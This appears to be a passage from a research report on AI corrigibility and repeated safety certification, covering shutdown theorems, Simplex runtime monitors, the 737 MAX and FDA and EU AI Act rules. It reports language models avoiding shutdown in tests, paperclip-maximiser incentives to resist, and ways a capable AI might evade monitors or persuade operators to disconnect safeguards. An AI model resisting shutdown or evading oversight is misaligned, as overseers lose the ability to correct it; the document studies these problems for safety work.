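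An agent with no preference either way could avoid this problem, but a useful agent will rarely lack one. Suppose an AI lives either a short life or a long one, discovers between 0 and 5 facts in it, and prefers more facts to fewer for a life of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Thornley's second theorem implies that the AI can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so it prefers one life to the other in at least 30. The third theorem implies that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about the future, the more it will give up now to control the button later. The two properties that cause trouble here, discriminating between outcomes and patience, also make an AI useful.

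Thorstad replies that a request to shut down gives an AI new information. If people urgently warn that carrying on would be disastrous, an AI that cares about the result should become more willing to stop. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same limit, since learning that people are horrified doesn't help a smile-maximiser produce more smiles. But Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that AIs will be this indifferent to people.

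The second theorem assumes that an agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. His agent would have preferences only between lives of the same length, and would choose at random between lives of different lengths.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips. It expects to make 10 if people shut it down early and 30 if they shut it down late, and resisting shutdown means making one fewer.

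| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Resist | 10% | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 and 30 with 29, ignores the change in the probabilities, and allows the shutdown. This works even though its goal is wrong, which is an advantage over approaches that need the AI to share some human values first. But it doesn't prevent resistance when the agent gives up nothing by resisting, for instance if the best site for a paperclip factory is on top of the button. The agent might also build helpers that resist, although exact copies of it would not.

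Thorstad describes tests by Cullen and colleagues, published in 2026, in which small agents collected coins on a grid. After training that rewarded variety in the length of their lives, the agents chose that length almost at random and still collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had. But Thorstad points out that if pressing a button would give an agent three more moves and many more coins, it should usually press it, and these agents press it only about half the time. People who want an AI to look after the distant future would find this a strange behavior to train into it.

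*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead defends giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. Such an AI would have a reason to stop if it escaped human control, but it would be badly suited to an open-ended mandate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty about human wishes, as in the off-switch game, with incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley proposes.

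The evidence about real systems comes only from low-stakes tests. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen language models that were solving mathematics problems. Midway, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, the two OpenAI models avoided it in 2 per cent of runs or less, and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Confused instructions therefore explain at least part of the result, which is little evidence of how an AI with a stable wrong goal would behave.

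### A proof of corrigibility, and its conditions

Nayebi (2025) makes the most ambitious recent attempt at a guarantee in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He gives the AI five goals in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. He weights them so that no success at the task can make up for breaching a safety goal.

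Nayebi proves that, in a single round, this AI always waits for approval, no matter how sure it is of its plan or how unreliable the human is. That removes the main weakness of the off-switch game. But the AI asks before everything it does, so it is closer to Bostrom's genie than to a sovereign. The safety goals also don't guarantee a good result, because the human still has to notice bad plans and reject them.

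For longer operation, Nayebi assumes that any new agent the AI creates inherits the five goals exactly. This is goal stability again, for a smaller and better-defined set of goals. He then bounds the chance of a failure over T rounds when the AI has learned its goals imperfectly. The conditions are much more restrictive than they look. Let γ be the weight the AI gives to each round relative to the one before, and let α₁ to α₄ be the weights of the safety goals, of which α₄ is the smallest. One of the required safety margins is at most α₄, and it must exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄) × γ / (1 − γ). The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, so:

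> α₄ > 8α₄ × γ / (1 − γ), which requires γ < 1/9

The theorem therefore covers only an AI that cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. Thornley expects this kind of impatience to make an agent useless. The bound also multiplies the learning error by a factor that grows with T. If γ is 0.1, the factor is 11,111 after five rounds and more than a billion after ten. The design may well behave better than the theorem guarantees.

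Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. He has in mind an AI that an attacker has altered. As with Rice's theorem, developers can still prove properties of a particular design. He also shows that checks over a fixed number of steps are feasible. Such checks are much closer to a certificate with a horizon than to a pre-launch proof.

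### Could a roughly corrigible AI correct itself?

Christiano is more hopeful. He argues that an AI that roughly wants what its operators want will also want them to be able to correct it, because they want that ability. It would tell them about its faults and help them make its successors more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the resulting state as a stable attractor, which training might reach by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

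The water tank's equation gives a way to picture the disagreement. Let x be how far an AI is from perfect corrigibility, and let each new version follow:

> x' = kx + w

Here w is the new error introduced by each change, and k is the share of the old error that remains. The Friendly AI researchers in effect assumed that k is 1, because an AI that keeps its goals also keeps any faults in them. Errors then add up unless w is zero, which is why the researchers wanted proof. Christiano thinks that k is below 1 near the target. If k is 0.8 and w is never above 0.1, an AI that starts within 0.5 of perfect stays within 0.5 through any number of changes. A good enough start would then make a perfect proof before launch unnecessary.

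Nobody has measured k, and there are reasons to doubt that it is below 1 for the errors that matter. An AI can correct only the faults it recognises. If it has slightly misunderstood what counts as manipulating its operators, it may pass the misunderstanding on to its successors in good faith. *The Veto Variable* raises the related objection that deference learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and a newly powerful AI would be in one. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, reporting in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown.

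I don't expect theory to settle this. Christiano's claim is partly about what training produces, so developers can look for evidence in weaker systems by planting a small fault and checking whether the next version has more or less of it. Such tests still wouldn't show whether more capable systems would give the same result.

### What the proof would have to add

The original pre-launch formula leaves no room for correction, because it requires every successor to pursue the same G for ever. A correctable version would have to let the goal change:

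> for all t ≥ 0 and all A in Succ(A₀, t): Pursues(A, G_t) and Corrigible(A)

G_t is the goal that the authorised operators have most recently set. What stays the same through every rewrite is now the procedure for changing the goal. To prove the second half of the formula, the developers would need to define and establish at least the following:

- **No influence over the decision.** The AI neither prevents a correction nor provokes one. Utility indifference achieves this only for simple cases.
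- **Honest reporting.** Operators can't correct an error that the AI hides from them, so it must not mislead them about its goals or its plans.
- **Inheritance and repair.** Every successor, helper and machine obeys corrections too, and the AI will pay a reasonable price to keep it that way. Soares and colleagues could not say what price is reasonable, since an AI told to preserve its button at all costs might spend everything it has on checking the button.
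- **A safe way to stop.** An AI halfway through putting up a building can't simply let go of the cranes. Someone has to specify what it should finish, and what it should leave alone.
- **Enough time.** *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that no regulation can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, so regulators limit its speed instead. The proof would similarly have to limit how much irreversible harm the AI can do before people notice an error and respond.
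- **Independence from the rest of the proof.** If corrigibility depends on the same lemma or the same memory chip as the goal, one fault can disable both.

The developers would also have to specify who may issue a correction and how the AI recognises one. A mistake in that rule would be especially hard to fix, because the AI would preserve it as reliably as the original design preserved G. The developers would therefore want a way to stop the AI without its cooperation, which would be reliable only while the AI was too weak or too confined to interfere.

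## What if an error is found in a certified system already in use?

People usually still control a certified system after they deploy it, so they can prepare for errors. A monitor detects when one of the certificate's assumptions fails, and a backup controller brings the system to a safe state. The developers then withdraw the certificate from every copy with the same error, fix the error, and certify the system again. This takes time, and the system has to stay safe until they finish.

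### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the certificate's assumptions still hold. In the water tank, it can calculate the disturbance from two readings a minute apart. The gentler controller follows the rule x' = 0.9x + w, so:

> w = x' − 0.9x

If the deviation rises from 0.5 metres to 0.6, then w is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. The certificate rests on the assumption that w never exceeds 0.1, so it no longer applies.

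These readings could come from a disturbance of 0.15, or from a permitted disturbance of 0.1 together with a jammed valve that removed none of the deviation. Engineers can investigate the cause later, but until then, the backup has to work in either case.

Some errors set off no alarm. Suppose the level sensor always reads 0.2 metres too low. The controller and the monitor both use the false readings, so the calculation still gives the true value of w, even though the real deviation can reach 1.2 metres. A second sensor of the same make might have the same fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which is about autonomous systems that perceive their surroundings, notes that different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together than identical copies.

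### The Simplex architecture

The pairing of a main and a backup controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to make upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a way to improve the product. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control program had stopped production.

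Factories could already run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. But this doesn't protect against a bug that all the copies share, and it makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones and nothing improves. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the whole system fails.

Simplex therefore combines different programs. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The *backup controller* is simpler and has stronger guarantees. A decision module switches to the backup when the main controller is no longer trustworthy. It can also return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

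*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast, unverified one. The fast program runs first. If it takes too long, or a quick check shows that its list is out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

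A steering command is often harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody may know which command is correct. The decision module can instead check whether the backup could still recover after the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no braking system can stop it in time, so a backup has to take over much earlier.

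They also describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was the pilot, whom nobody could have formally verified.

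Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and allow the backup to be unverified too. Their decision module works as follows:

1. It starts with a stored plan that it knows will keep the system safe indefinitely.
2. The main controller proposes a command, and the backup proposes a complete plan that begins with that command.
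3. The module simulates the new plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the next command in whichever plan the module has stored.

A safe plan is therefore always available, even if both controllers fail or the simulation takes too long. Mehmood and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated F-16s that neural networks flew across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had full control, but all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with the decision module.

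This approach suits AI systems that nobody can verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting a learned controller's authority so that the controller can use its full abilities only while the safety assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can also change the main controller without repeating the safety proof. But the proof still depends on the world model, and a decision module with a wrong model may approve a plan that ends in a crash.

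### Why switching off is not always safe

Mehmood and colleagues give different safe plans for different machines. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can fly to the nearest emergency landing site. A group of fast fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so they might fly in non-overlapping circles until people intervene.

The backup also needs its own certificate. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has fewer safety rules than the main system and a world model with weaker assumptions. If both controllers assume that the road is dry, rain invalidates both certificates. A backup that drives slowly enough for a wet road will still work.

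### The tank's failed assumption

The gentler controller's certificate allows any deviation up to 1 metre, so it leaves no margin if w exceeds 0.1. Suppose that demand grows and w reaches 0.15. The result depends on the level at that moment:

> from 1 metre: 0.9 × 1 + 0.15 = 1.05, which is unsafe
>
> from 0.9 metres: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.96, which is safe

In both cases the monitor detects the larger disturbance only at the next reading. It then switches to the old controller, which keeps any deviation up to 1 metre within bounds, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.95. But by then, a tank that started with a deviation of 1 metre has already overflowed or run dry.

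The margin must therefore cover the delay in detection. If the backup takes over after d minutes, the tank is safe only if its deviation at the start was at most:

> 1.5 − 0.5 / 0.9ᵈ

| Delay before the backup takes over | Largest safe deviation at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.94 metres |
| 2 minutes | 0.88 metres |
| 5 minutes | 0.65 metres |
| 10 minutes | 0.07 metres |
| 11 minutes | None |

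The company could have avoided the failure without predicting the exact disturbance. The old controller can hold the tank within 1 metre as long as the disturbance w is at most 0.2. If the company had used the gentler controller only for deviations up to 0.88 metres, a sudden disturbance of 0.2 could have raised the deviation to at most 0.992 metres, and the backup could then have taken over.

Relying on the backup also assumes that the valves can still respond strongly enough in an emergency. The company must regularly test this, because it introduced the gentler controller when the valves were wearing out, and the backup works them harder.

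### Withdrawing the certificate from every copy

The backup makes one tank safe. If other towns use the same controller, the developers have to decide which of their certificates to withdraw.

| Error | Certificates to withdraw |
|---|---|
| Demand in one town exceeds the limit set for that town | That town's, and any others that used the same faulty forecast |
| A type of valve wears out faster than the model predicts | Those for every tank with that valve |
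| The program or a step in the proof is wrong | Those for every copy that relies on it |
| The verifier has a bug that can make it accept bad proofs | All those it approved, possibly including the backup's |

The developers can stop all the copies quickly only if they know where each one is running and which assumptions its certificate uses. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and the flaw causes an accident in each copy about once every 10,000 days. The developers should expect one accident if they take ten days to stop all the copies, and ten accidents if they take a hundred.

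Some copies of the system may be impossible to reach. A certificate with a finite horizon limits the damage, because an unreachable copy loses its permission to run when the certificate expires. But something on the machine has to enforce the expiry. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that provably works only for a limited time, or that has a remote off switch. Such hardware would not stop people from running a downloaded AI model on ordinary computers.

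Stopping every copy at once can also be dangerous. One delivery van can safely pull over, but a thousand vans stopping on the same morning might block roads that ambulances need. A certificate for a single van doesn't cover this, so the developers need a separate plan for a mass withdrawal.

### Repairing the error and certifying again

Once the tank is safe, the company has to correct its world model. Raising the limit on w just enough to silence the alarm would be a mistake, since demand may still be growing. Suppose the company investigates and can justify a limit of 0.15 for the coming years. With the gentler controller, the smallest set that keeps the tank inside is then 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5 metres, which is unsafe. With the old controller, it is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 metres.

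The company therefore replaces the worn valves and goes back to the old controller, this time permanently. It certifies the set |x| ≤ 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres. Even if the tank is at 1 metre when the old controller takes over, it will enter this set within eight minutes. But the old controller was the backup, so the company now needs a new backup.

Other errors need different repairs. If the tank caused harm that no rule prohibited, the company has to change the specification. If a step in the proof was wrong, the tank may have been safe all along, and a corrected proof may be enough.

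Sha and colleagues describe a cautious way to install the repaired program. It first runs alongside the old one without controlling anything, while a monitor checks its output. Once the output has settled, the system switches to the new program. If the switch fails, the old program can take control again. They built a demonstration in which a computer balanced a pendulum. Audience members could put any bug into the new control program, and no bug could make the control worse than before.

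### What this procedure cannot repair

A backup can bring a system to a safe state, but it can't undo harm already done. If a warehouse robot kills someone, the next certificate can protect only other people. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, developers can't rely on learning from it and have to prevent it with margins set in advance.

Slow or unmeasured harm may continue through many renewals. If the tank's lining released a little lead into the water, the level sensor wouldn't detect it, and the damage might take years to appear in medical records. Certifying the tank every month wouldn't help, because each check would rely on the same kind of reading.

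The poisoned water also shows what happens when a specification omits a harm. Every assumption in the certificate could be true and every proof correct, so nothing would trigger the monitor's alarm. Someone outside the system, such as a doctor, would have to notice that people were ill and report it, and the company or a regulator would have to act.

The procedure also fails if the system can prevent its own shutdown. Sha requires that no fault in the complex program can corrupt the simple one, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware. One of the 1995 demonstrations used three computers and could tolerate an attacker with full control of any one of them.

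Mehmood and colleagues' theorem covers every command the main controller can give, including hostile ones. It doesn't cover anything their model leaves out, such as the controller persuading an operator to disconnect the decision module. A faulty controller would find such a gap only by accident, whereas a capable AI with a reason to avoid shutdown could look for one. The developers would need separate evidence that the AI is confined or corrigible.

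### Dickson's critique and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification was unlikely to give strong guarantees against the main threats from AI. Ammann replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's central objection was that a proof applies to a simplified model, not to the world. Ammann agreed, but replied that a model can be vague and still be true, as when it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model turns out to be wrong, a runtime monitor can detect this and switch to a more cautious policy. This answer works when the error affects something the monitor measures and the margin covers the delay, so it would have saved the tank at 0.9 metres but not the one at 1 metre.

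The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He said that developers who prove something about a world model still have to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, though, because it checks some of the assumptions the guarantee depends on. Another commenter thought "guaranteed safe AI" a misnomer if the approach only adds some imperfect layers of protection, and the name can indeed suggest that nothing is left to check.

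Dickson thought the defenders were promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann answered that a proven upper limit, such as 1 per cent, also counts as a guarantee. Such a limit can help people find errors. If 100 independent systems each have at most a 1 per cent chance of failing in a month, the chance that five or more fail that month is only about 0.3 per cent, so a regulator who saw five failures would have good reason to suspect the certificates.

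Dickson also thought that a proof would require very detailed data about the starting conditions. Ammann replied that a range of possible values is often enough, which is convincing for systems like the tank. The same applies to recovery, since the backup can take over without an exact reading of the level, as long as the deviation is no more than 1 metre.

Dickson illustrated the gap between software and the physical world with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified the design of the onboard software, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed. Ammann accepted that existing verified systems are simpler than the ones she hopes for, and that they took a lot of work. The Mars landing also shows a limit of backup controllers. A spacecraft halfway through a landing may have no safe state to return to, whereas an F-16 can climb away from danger.

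Her best answer was to Dickson's claim that guarantees would cover only short periods. With black-box Simplex, she explained, developers need to check the main controller only a couple of steps ahead, provided the backup can recover from wherever those steps lead. For the tank, they need to check only one minute ahead. But someone still has to show that the backup's plan is safe indefinitely, which is easy for a parked car and much harder for an AI that has already distributed software to other computers.

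The two sides partly agreed on what could be guaranteed. Dickson doubted that anyone could give guarantees about dangerous DNA, drones or chatbots, and he was even more sceptical about guarantees against loss of control over AI. Ammann agreed that chatbots were a poor fit, because language is too open-ended, and recommended the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids. She proposed checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would be easier than simulating a whole body, but it would rule out some useful gene therapies.

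Omohundro, in a comment, suggested instead that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences on an approved list. People could easily repair such a list by removing any sequence that turned out to be dangerous. But they couldn't recall a virus that someone had already made and released, so Dickson's doubts have the most force here.

He expected AI to help with proofs, but thought its help with models and specifications would come too late to matter. AI has since produced proofs about software on a huge scale, while work on physical systems has advanced more slowly. Developers can therefore expect to repair a faulty proof much sooner than a faulty model of a hospital or a supply chain.

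Dickson's last objection was that people can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggested cryptographic checks and hardware that resists tampering. These would be especially useful during a withdrawal, when the developers have to find every copy of a faulty program. But a digital signature can't show that a valve is in good condition, so someone still has to inspect it.

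## How does repeated certification work in practice today?

Regulators rarely ask for a mathematical proof when they certify an aircraft or a medical device. Most certificates in force rest on tests, documents and engineering arguments. Their record is therefore evidence about the procedure of repeated certification, such as whether people reassess the right things after a change, but not about how well proofs would work.

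Aviation has a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA wrote the report after two crashes of the 737 MAX, which had passed certification less than two years before the first crash.

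### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, which had larger engines and used less fuel. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

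Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the change affects, comply with the safety rules. It doesn't have to reassess the rest. The changed parts normally have to meet the latest rules, but the FAA allows exceptions, for instance where meeting them would be impractical or add little to safety. The Boeing 737 MAX had to satisfy a mixture of rules dating from 1967 onwards.

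This saves work in the same way as a modular proof, but under the Changed Product Rule engineers had to notice the dependencies themselves, whereas a proof checker rejects a modular proof if someone overlooks one.

They missed an important one. The new engines affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added a control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail must move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a "relatively benign" system that became "much more aggressive".

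The review found that MCAS's hazard assessments did not consistently reflect its new design, and that nobody had adequately checked whether the old assumptions still held. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration. It never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent the FAA, which were so long and fragmented that the reviewers struggled to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

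#### A number that depended on the pilots

Aviation rules do contain numerical targets. A failure that would be catastrophic should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts with assumptions about how the crew will respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false sensor reading triggers a system like MCAS once in 100,000 hours, and that pilots fail to recover one time in 10,000:

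> 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

This just meets the target. If pilots actually fail one time in ten, the rate is one crash in a million hours, a thousand times the target, even though the aircraft is the same.

Boeing's hazard assessment assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would act immediately to relieve them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the crews in both accidents did not behave that way. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator scenario in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

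In effect, the pilots were the backup controller for MCAS, and nobody had shown that they could take over in time. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual, so many pilots didn't know it existed, and the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need didn't fully understand it.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The reviewers did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities use it. But the FAA office supervising Boeing had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the checks.

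#### Two crashes and a repair

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, and that one was faulty. MCAS reacted to a danger that did not exist and pushed the nose down. When the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later.

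On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted movements of the tail. The next month, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. As a first correction, the new instructions still depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding in time, an assumption that had just failed.

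Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Three days later the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, after many other countries had already done so.

The repair removed most of the reliance on pilots responding quickly. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. The FAA also required new training, including time in a simulator. It lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, 20 months after issuing it.

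People found the error, withdrew the aircraft and certified it again, but 346 passengers and crew had died before it was withdrawn. The FAA grounded the aircraft quickly once it decided to. The harmful delay was the four months between the first order and the second crash, when the authorities had good evidence of a fault but chose a weaker remedy than grounding.

#### What the incremental approval missed

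The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule when certifying the 737 MAX. The rule worked for separate changes but didn't adequately cover their cumulative effects, their interactions or the way people would use the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two deadly crashes of a "compliant" aircraft in under five months showed that the rules were flawed. Features of the MAX that looked acceptable separately were dangerous together. This differs from bio-creep, in which every approved update is slightly worse than the last.

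The reviewers recommended evaluating how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crews. That would have helped with MCAS, but it reduces the savings that make incremental approval attractive. Twenty changes have 190 possible interactions between pairs, plus those among larger groups. The reviewers suggested analyzing each change in proportion to its effect on the aircraft, which again requires someone to estimate that effect first.

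A proof about the MCAS code alone would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the software responded to the false reading much as its designers had intended. A proof about the whole aircraft might have exposed the danger, but only if its world model included a faulty sensor, the repeated commands and a pilot who takes ten seconds to react.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

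A manufacturer may improve an AI program for hospitals several times a year, and a full application for every update would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out a range of future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Congress gave these plans a legal basis by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices. The FDA explained in a webinar that a manufacturer does not need to file a supplementary application for a change consistent with its approved plan.

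According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results that the new version must achieve.
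- The **impact assessment** covers the risks and benefits of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The last part deals with the kind of problem the Changed Product Rule missed. The manufacturer must also assess the effect on the rest of the device, including any hardware the software controls.

The guidance contains hypothetical examples of changes on each side of the line:

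| Device | The plan covers | The manufacturer must apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Claiming that the monitor can now predict instability before it begins |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Running it on new smartphones whose cameras meet an agreed standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
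| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients by the agreed method | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the monitor example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, and it has gained a useful ability. The manufacturer still has to apply again before advertising that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The ventilator example shows that the FDA approves the method as well as the goal, so a manufacturer can't make the planned change and then choose a more convenient test.

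#### A fixed standard for comparison

Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Feng and colleagues had recommended the same kind of double comparison after their simulations of bio-creep. Sampling error aside, if the original monitor detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the agreed margin is 2 percentage points, no version may detect fewer than 88 per cent, however many updates there are.

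This protection lasts only until the next full review. Many devices reach the American market after the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the FDA compares the new product with the version before any planned updates. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version through a later application, it can compare new products with that version instead. Small losses could then accumulate unless reviewers also check earlier versions.

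#### Who checks the updates

The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer tests each update. If an update fails because of the planned change itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or get a court order. Manufacturers should also monitor devices in use, and the guidance suggests considering in advance when to go back to an earlier version.

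Approval legally requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, or substantial equivalence to an older device, but not a proven limit on the chance of harm. The tests can still give numerical results, such as a confidence interval for the share of misplaced feeding tubes that a program detects. Those results apply to patients like the ones in the test data, but don't cover hospitals where the equipment is different or staff learn to ignore the alarm.

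A plan combines features of a single approval and repeated certification. The FDA approves the procedure once for a whole family of versions, and the manufacturer applies it to each version. This works only while the manufacturer can describe changes in advance. If a company replaces a narrow image classifier with a general-purpose model, the new model probably falls outside the approved family.

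The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. It is not legally binding, so manufacturers may propose other ways to meet the law. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA also planned to publish final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*).

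Few companies have tried the procedure. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of devices with AI features did not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) from 2023 to 2025, and called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Because so few manufacturers use the plans, there is little evidence yet about how well they prevent bad updates.

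Other countries may also adopt such plans. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Generative AI will be harder to regulate this way because its possible outputs are much more varied than a diagnosis or an alarm. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

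### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for "high-risk" AI systems, which include programs for hiring, education and credit decisions. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. The provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

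For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not require a new one. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. Its documents include a plan to retrain the program every three months and set limits on the error rate for different groups of applicants. If a retrained version stays within the plan, the company doesn't need another assessment. The company does need one if it starts selling the program as a tool for choosing which employees to promote, even if the code hasn't changed.

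An employer that substantially modifies the hiring program it bought also takes on the legal duties of a provider, including the new assessment. This is sensible, because the original company may not know about the change.

The main weakness is that providers can assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act themselves. Outside bodies have a larger role in some biometric systems and in products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices. The hiring company would therefore decide whether its own change was substantial, and an authority might examine that decision only later. By contrast, the FDA reads the plan before the manufacturer can use it.

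The Act became law in 2024, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. So there is almost no practical experience with the rule.

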